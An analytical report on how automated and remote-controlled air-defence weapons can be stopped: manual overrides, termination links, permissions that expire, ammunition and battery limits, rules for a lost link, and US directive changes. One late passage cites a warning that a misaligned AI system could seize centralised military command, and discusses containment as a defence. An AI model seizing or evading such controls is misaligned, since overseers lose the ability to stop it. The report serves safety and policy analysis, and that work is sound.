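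In March 2024 a Russian strike on a convoy near Pokrovsk, Ukraine, destroyed two vehicles that analysts identified as Patriot launchers. People have to drive and reload the launchers, so even a battery that fires by remote control cannot keep everyone away from them all the time.

Whether an override justifies the danger to its operators depends heavily on what the weapon might hit. Suppose a battery becomes dangerous once in ten years, and an override within reach raises the chance of stopping it by 15 percentage points, as in the calculation for a crew that recognises half of all failures. With M at 2, the override saves 0.1 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.03 lives a year. If five people have to stay near the launchers to operate it, and each one's yearly risk of death rises by 1 percentage point, it causes 0.05 deaths a year. In a heavy missile war, the override could therefore kill more people than it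 saves. But if the battery might shoot down an airliner with 290 people aboard, the same override saves more than four lives a year.

Posting soldiers at the launchers also takes them away from other work. A THAAD battery has 90 soldiers and six launchers, according to NDTV. Keeping one soldier at each launcher around the clock in three shifts would occupy 18 of them, a fifth of the battery, and they would spend almost all of their shifts waiting. The Army can hardly spare them, since Altman describes air defence crews as among the most overstretched in the American military.

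### Partial stops and quick restarts

Crews would have an easier choice if they could switch off part of the defence instead of all of it. If a partial stop removes a fraction a of the protection and prevents a fraction m of the harm from a faulty weapon, the threshold becomes aA/(aA + mM). The fractions below are invented, and A is again 10 in battle and 0.1 in quiet conditions.

| Response | Protection lost | Harm prevented | Threshold in battle | Threshold in quiet conditions |
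|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole weapon | 100% | 100% | 83% | 5% |
| Require approval of each shot | 40% | 80% | 71% | 2% |
| Halt one launcher of eight, if it alone is faulty | 12.5% | 100% | 38% | 0.6% |
| Hold fire for 30 seconds of a ten-minute attack | 5% | 90% | 22% | 0.3% |

Requiring a person to approve each shot keeps the radar and computer working for the crew. In manual mode, the Stark's Phalanx could not have fired on its own, but an official quoted in Associated Press' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said it "should have provided alarms". Scharre calls approval a "natural fail-safe", but says armed forces must weigh that benefit against the military disadvantages of requiring approval.

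Those disadvantages are greatest for close-in guns. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. When the missile was a nautical mile from the Gravely, the crew had little more than five seconds left. The proposal allows for such cases by excluding time-critical defensive systems, and it lets commanders waive the rule in other cases. It would therefore leave most of the weapons in this report unchanged.

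Halting a single launcher works well if the fault is in that launcher. But if the fault is in the computer that commands all eight, the computer can fire from another. Halting one launcher might then prevent only an eighth of the harm while giving up an eighth of the protection, which puts the threshold back at 83 percent. The crew needs a quick way to tell where the fault is, such as a lamp at each launcher that shows whether it has received an order to fire.

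A short hold has the lowest threshold, so even everyday faults can justify one. In the earlier example, each alarm had a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify a full stop even on a quiet night but high enough for a 30-second hold. The figures are less reliable during an attack, because missiles don't arrive evenly. If a whole salvo arrives during those 30 seconds, the hold does as much harm as a full stop.

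The hold also has to end on time, so the crew should cut only the firing voltage and leave the computers running. Requiring a separate restart after the reset, as factories do, would add perhaps a second if both controls are side by side.

The system must also make it hard for the crew to forget that a weapon is off. The Hanit's Barak system was off for an hour without the captain knowing. A repeating alarm at the captain's station would have made that much less likely. It would also be safer than a timer that re-arms the weapon automatically, because a timer could re-arm a faulty weapon while the crew was still looking for the fault.

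## Defensive weapons with no crew beside them

During the Iranian attack on Al Udeid, two Patriot crews stayed close to their launchers. A crew that could do the same work from another country would be far safer and could serve several bases. But it would have no key, breaker or cable within reach, and it could stop the weapon only through whatever shutoff the designers had installed at the weapon's end of the communications link.

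### How far the move has gone

Armed forces have gone furthest in separating crews from weapons with networked missile launchers such as Patriot's. The U.S. Army's Integrated Battle Command System, which Poland also uses, lets a command post fire a launcher using data from other units' radars. People still supervise these weapons but may be kilometres from the missiles.

Ukraine uses remote defence in combat on a large scale. Its pilots steer small interceptor drones into Russian attack drones by video link, and on some models software takes over for the final approach. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that its uncrewed boats had shot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and two fighter jets in May 2025. Operators control these boats from a distance, so the boats are not necessarily automated. An interceptor drone can do only limited harm, because it destroys itself on its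 first target. In 2016, Scharre compared a single-use munition, which can hit at most one wrong target, with an armed drone that keeps firing until it runs out of missiles.

The evidence is thinner for remote weapons that select targets themselves. Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian gun turret designed to find and shoot down drones with little human help. Its developers said in 2025 that a prototype had destroyed several drones in a trial at the front. In 2021 the Pentagon released video of an uncrewed ship, the Ranger, launching an SM-6 missile from a container on its deck. This was also a trial, and a single launch doesn't show that such a ship could defend itself or anyone else.

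The Pentagon is reorganising to buy more weapons of this kind. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of one manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a November memo meant to speed up the purchase and fielding of weapons against drones. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the next steps in December. These organisational steps don't establish that any remote automated defence is in service.

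### When the link fails

Designers of a remote weapon must decide in advance what it will do if it loses contact with its supervisor. Scharre describes three rules for an uncrewed vehicle. Under a fail-safe rule, it attacks only targets that a person has already authorised and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A fail-dangerous rule also allows it limited lethal force in self-defence. A fail-deadly rule lets it attack targets that nobody has authorised.

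Suppose an uncrewed missile boat is guarding a strait, 15 kilometres from the ship that controls it. The operator authorises an attack on a vessel laying mines, but jamming cuts the link. The boat's radar then detects an aircraft flying low and straight towards it, and a speedboat heading for a tanker.

| Rule | Minelayer, already authorised | Low aircraft | Speedboat near the tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
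| Fail-safe | Attacks | Jams it but doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Fail-dangerous | Attacks | Fires if it judges that it is under attack | Doesn't fire |
| Fail-deadly | Attacks | Fires | May fire |

If the aircraft is a missile, it will probably sink the fail-safe boat, which has nobody aboard. If it is a friendly helicopter coming to find out why the boat has gone silent, the fail-dangerous boat may kill the helicopter's crew. If the speedboat belongs to a coastguard, only the fail-deadly boat endangers it.

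Even under the fail-safe rule, the operator can no longer cancel the attack on the minelayer if it surrenders or turns out to be a fishing vessel. A purely defensive weapon could follow a stricter rule and stop firing altogether, which is what Scharre means by "fail-safe" when he discusses the supervised weapons already in service.

An enemy who can jam the link can trigger whichever rule the designers chose for a lost connection. Jamming disarms a fail-safe weapon just before an attack, or leaves a fail-deadly weapon without a supervisor, possibly while friendly aircraft are nearby. Scharre accepts that fail-deadly may sometimes be the less risky choice for friendly forces, but he wants armed forces to weigh the risks of accidents and hacking first.

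The stopping rule from the last section helps with this choice. Losing the link makes it more likely that the weapon is faulty, because a hacker may have cut the link. It also raises A, the loss from going undefended, because an attack may be about to begin. If the boat defends only itself, A is close to zero in lives, so the case for disarming it is strong, though a navy would also count the price of the boat and its missiles. If a crewed ship relies on those missiles, A is as high as it would be for a weapon on the ship's own deck.

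A weapon that has stopped responding is a problem even if it doesn't fire. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, with comparing it to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands. Friendly forces would have to avoid the area, and someone would eventually have to approach the weapon without knowing whether it was still live.

An external safety switch on an uncrewed weapon would help the people who recover it, but it would also help an enemy who reached it first. In 2022, Iranian ships briefly seized unarmed American uncrewed vessels in two incidents. If such a vessel were armed, whoever boarded it might have the physical access that a crew would use to keep the weapon safe.

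### A separate termination link

Engineers who test rockets have long needed to stop a machine that nobody can reach. Many test rockets carry a flight termination system, which can destroy the rocket or shut down its engines if it leaves its planned path. In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground sends a coded radio command. The receivers on board have their own antennas and batteries and are wired directly to the explosive charges or engine valves, so the system can work even if the guidance computer has failed.

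American launch safety rules require a rocket's destruct system to have a design reliability of 99.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating this only by testing complete systems would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, so engineers rely heavily on duplicate equipment and tests of individual parts. Even when the system fires, the rocket can take time to break up. When SpaceX's first full Starship rocket tumbled out of control in April 2023, its destruct charges fired, but the rocket held together for about another 40 seconds.

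On a defensive gun, the receiver could open a relay in the firing circuit, which would be the closest remote equivalent to the Aegis key. The receiver would need no connection to the gun's computer. If it could only stop the gun, someone who stole its codes could disable the weapon but not fire it.

The main weakness of a radio stop is jamming, because a commander in battle can't keep other transmitters off the frequency as a test range can. If designers have the receiver stop the gun when a command arrives, jamming blocks the stop. If they let the gun fire only while a steady signal arrives, jamming disarms it. Designers face the same choice when wiring a stop button, but jamming lets an enemy break the connection from a distance.

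In the earlier common-cause calculation, an independent override within the crew's reach cut the failure rate from 30.7 percent to 1.5 percent. If a termination link works on command, jamming blocks it 20 percent of the time, and the receiver or relay fails in 5 percent of the remaining cases, the link fails 24 percent of the time. If it fails independently of the software stop, both fail in about 7.4 percent of cases.

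But an enemy who has hacked the gun also has a strong reason to jam the termination link. If the two attacks always happen together, the failure rate rises back to about 30 percent. The separate receiver then still helps with ordinary faults, but not with hacking, when an override is needed most.

### Permission that expires

A remote weapon can also be set to disarm itself unless its supervisor keeps renewing permission to fire. A timer holds a relay in the firing circuit closed for a fixed period, and each authenticated renewal restarts the countdown. This timer resembles the watchdog timer described earlier, except that the signal comes from the supervisor instead of the weapon's own program. It has to be separate hardware, because a hacker who controlled the main computer could stop a timer running on it.

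The difficult decision is how long each permission should last. Suppose the link to a Phalanx-type gun occasionally drops out for harmless reasons, for five seconds on average but usually less. The chance that a dropout outlasts a permission of T seconds is then roughly e^(−T/5).

| Permission lasts | Most rounds the gun can fire after losing the link | Chance that a harmless dropout disarms it |
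|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 150 | 67% |
| 10 s | 750 | 14% |
| 20 s | 1,500 | 2% |
| 30 s | 1,550 (all) | 0.2% |

Any permission in the table short enough to limit a runaway gun would leave the base undefended after most dropouts, and any long enough to outlast those dropouts would let the gun empty its magazine.

Designers could avoid part of this trade-off by counting rounds instead of seconds. If each permission covered 150 rounds, a dropout while the gun was idle would have no effect, and a runaway gun could fire at most 150 rounds. But the gun might fire that burst hours after its supervisor had lost contact, when a friendly aircraft could be overhead. This method suits a slow-firing launcher better, because each permission can cover one missile.

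The renewal also has to come from a person who is paying attention. If the console sends it automatically, the signal shows only that the link works. An operator who has to press a button every ten seconds will press it 2,880 times in an eight-hour shift, and may soon do so out of habit. A hacker who has taken over the console could also send the renewals, so the button needs its own connection to the transmitter. A supervisor who sees nothing wrong will keep renewing permission for a weapon with a design error.

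### Batteries, timers and empty magazines

Treaty law already requires certain weapons to disarm themselves without any link to an operator. Under a 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it when a component, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If self-destruction fails in 10 percent of mines, the backup can fail in at most 1 percent of those.

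The firing circuit of a remote turret could run on its own battery, with enough charge for one night. Unlike with a software timer, no command could make the battery outlast its charge. A turret that had lost contact would therefore be safe to approach the next day. The battery would do little to stop a gun that was firing at the wrong target, because the gun would run out of ammunition long before the battery was drained. An enemy who learned the schedule could also wait for the battery to run down.

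Loading less ammunition limits the harm immediately. An unwatched gun loaded with only 150 rounds could do no more harm than a fully loaded Phalanx does before an alert operator stops it. This limit would work without a link or anyone noticing the fault. But the gun could fire only one two-second burst at an incoming missile before someone had to reload it.

The same trade-off applies to missile launchers. A launcher that carries four missiles instead of 16 can fire only a quarter as many by mistake before it is reloaded, but in a long attack people would have to reload it four times as often. Each reload would bring them back to the launcher, which the remote link was supposed to keep them away from.

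### A crew nearby

Scharre suggests keeping people in a vehicle near an uncrewed weapon, though farther from the enemy. In his proposal, they approve each target over short-range radio that is hard to jam, but a nearby crew could also supervise an automated defence.

Distance makes a large difference because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator and the jammer have similar antennas and a clear path to the weapon, the jammer can match the operator's signal only if its power is

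operator's power × (jammer's distance ÷ operator's distance)².

A jammer 30 kilometres from the weapon needs 900 times the operator's power if the operator is 1 kilometre from the weapon, but only equal power if the operator is also 30 kilometres away. Real links are harder to jam because they use aimed antennas and spread the signal over many frequencies, but it still helps for the operator to be close.

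A nearby crew can also use a cable to hold the weapon's firing relay closed, as described earlier, or drive over and disable the weapon. Covering 500 metres at 30 kilometres an hour takes one minute. That is too late for a gun firing continuously, but a launcher that fires once a minute would launch only one or two more missiles. The crew would have to approach a weapon that might be firing, so driving over is more useful once the weapon has run out of ammunition or stopped firing.

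None of these substitutes does everything a person at the switch can. Ammunition limits and batteries work under jamming, but they limit good and bad shots alike. Termination links and renewable permission let a person decide, but they depend on radio. A designer would do best to combine them, for example by using a small magazine, a separate battery and a termination link, because jamming defeats only the link.

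### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons let supervised defensive weapons skip senior review only where people were present. The 2023 version largely dropped that condition.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defence of a staffed base | Exempt from senior review | Exempt, even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
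| Supervised defence of a crewed vehicle or ship | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Exempt on board or over a network |
| Supervised defence of an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Needs senior review | Exempt |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link | Must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |

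The exemptions apply only to defences against equipment, not people. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, wrote that the new version of the directive no longer required people to be located with the weapon, which had let them shut it down by hand. He had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he knew its purpose. But the 2012 text did not mention manual shutdown or require a hardware switch, and senior officials could still approve a weapon with no people beside it.

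Scharre also noticed that the new exemption for uncrewed vehicles omits a limit in the exemption for crewed ones, which covers only local defence against urgent or massed attacks. He concluded that the military could put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. Breaking Defense quoted the analyst Zachary Kallenborn making a similar point about armed robots that defend themselves. The broader exemption is odd because losing an uncrewed vessel doesn't directly kill anyone, which makes it easier to insist on a weapon that stops when there is doubt.

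Exempt weapons must go through normal procurement and testing, and officials have to record why an exemption applies. The exemption covers only "operator-supervised" weapons, which by definition must let operators intervene and end engagements. A fail-deadly weapon arguably doesn't qualify, since its operators can't intervene after the link fails. But the definition concerns what a weapon is designed to allow, so a manufacturer could argue that its weapon qualifies because operators can intervene whenever the link works. The 2012 rule on lost links left less room for that argument, although it covered only semi-autonomous weapons.

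The 2023 directive has more detailed requirements on control and security. Operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, and accurate feedback on its status. The hardware and software must have protection against tampering and hacking appropriate to the harm an intruder could cause. Testers must attack the software repeatedly during development, and check after later changes that critical safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, the Pentagon's ethical principles also require the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Either a software stop command or a key in the firing circuit could meet all of these requirements.

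Scharre considered some of the directive's new wording softer. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The 2023 version also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. Accepting some risk is realistic, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the directive doesn't set a number for what is acceptable.

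### The rewrite of 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon must also review it every year to keep up with AI. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command and operational authorities. That aim could support a strict rule on lost links, since a weapon that picks new targets on its own is no longer following orders. It could equally lead to stronger authentication of orders, without any provision for stopping a weapon by hand.

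In questions published by his office, Senator Gallego asked Hegseth to explain by June 26 how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to turn host countries against American bases. This is a practical concern with remote defences, because an enemy could benefit from a single missile fired at an airliner near an allied base, even if the weapon's owner regained control a minute later.

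Congress has concentrated on other uses of AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's proposal to extend the directive to mission planning. This would help if a program produced a bad list of targets, but it would not give anyone a way to stop a launcher. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

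*Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. This proposal would matter more for remote defences. Officials who reviewed a networked defence on that basis would have to ask how to stop the network, not just one launcher.

International texts don't require people to be present either. In 2023 government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that states should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Later drafts from the same talks mention self-destruction and self-deactivation as ways to do this. Timers, batteries and small magazines would fit that approach well.

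### For and against a required human role

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the case for taking people out of the decision is strongest on a battlefield where the enemy has cut communications, because a weapon that needs permission may be useless there. But the group argues that mistakes are also most dangerous there, because nobody can recall the weapon. Its proposed five-second minimum for human decisions excludes time-critical defensive weapons, so it would not settle the question for air defence. A rule on what a weapon must do when its link fails would fit those weapons better, because it would not slow them down while the link worked.

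Writing for the Army War College, Deveraux (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *A Human-Centric Framework*, arguing that policy should not fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. He considers people always in control, because they design the weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. He wants policy to spell out how commanders should make those choices. His framework covers training and certification, authority to use the weapon, restrictions on each mission, and accountability when something goes wrong.

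Deveraux is right that many effective limits are set before activation. A commander who loads fewer rounds, sets a shorter timer or keeps the weapon away from civilian air routes reduces the harm from almost any failure. For a remote weapon, these choices may do more good than a stop button whose signal an enemy can jam. But a commander can't account in advance for a hacker who later changes the program. Deveraux's argument that people remain in control because they set the weapon's limits holds only while the weapon stays within those limits.

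He also treats missile defence as teamwork between people and machines rather than as the use of autonomous weapons. That description fits a crew that actively checks what its weapon is doing better than it fits a remote launcher, which might have to act alone after losing contact. He also proposes a database of accidents like those kept for aviation safety, which would be useful whichever side is right. If it also recorded near misses and unnecessary stops, it could supply figures that outsiders now lack on how often crews intervene and how often they are right to do so.

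### Limiting what one break-in can reach

Remote operation can put many weapons under the control of a few people and computers. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that as machines replace people in a force, control could shrink to a single point that a hacker, a plotter inside the force or a misaligned AI system could seize. In a force made up of people, subordinates can question or refuse an order. A crew with its own key can refuse by leaving the weapons switched off, and moving the crew away removes that check.

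Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. The first is authentication, so that weapons act only on genuine orders. The second is containment, which limits how many weapons any one command post or computer can reach and avoids flaws that all of them share. The third is a check on the orders, such as requiring two people to agree. He expects armed forces to welcome authentication and containment, which protect a commander's control, and to resist checks that restrict the commander.

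Containment reduces the chance of a disaster, but not necessarily the average number of weapons lost. Suppose one command post controls 60 launchers and has a 2 percent chance each year of being hacked. A hacker who broke in would control all 60, so the force would lose an average of 1.2 launchers a year. If the launchers are instead divided among six posts, each with the same 2 percent chance, the average is still 1.2, and the chance of losing at least one group rises to about 11 percent. But if the break-ins are independent, the chance of losing all 60 in the same year falls to less than one in ten billion.

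If one break-in in ten uses a flaw that all six posts share, the chance of losing everything goes back up to about 1.1 percent a year, more than half of what it was with a single post. Dividing the network therefore loses most of its benefit unless the posts run different software, which means paying to write, test and maintain several versions.

Physical controls can make containment more reliable. Each launcher could have a cable or selector switch that connects it to only one command post, so that a hacked post could not send orders to launchers assigned to other posts. A technician would have to go to the launcher to change the connection. This would also make the network less useful in battle. If an attack destroyed one post, its launchers would stand idle until a technician reached them, even if a neighbouring post had a clear view of the incoming missiles.
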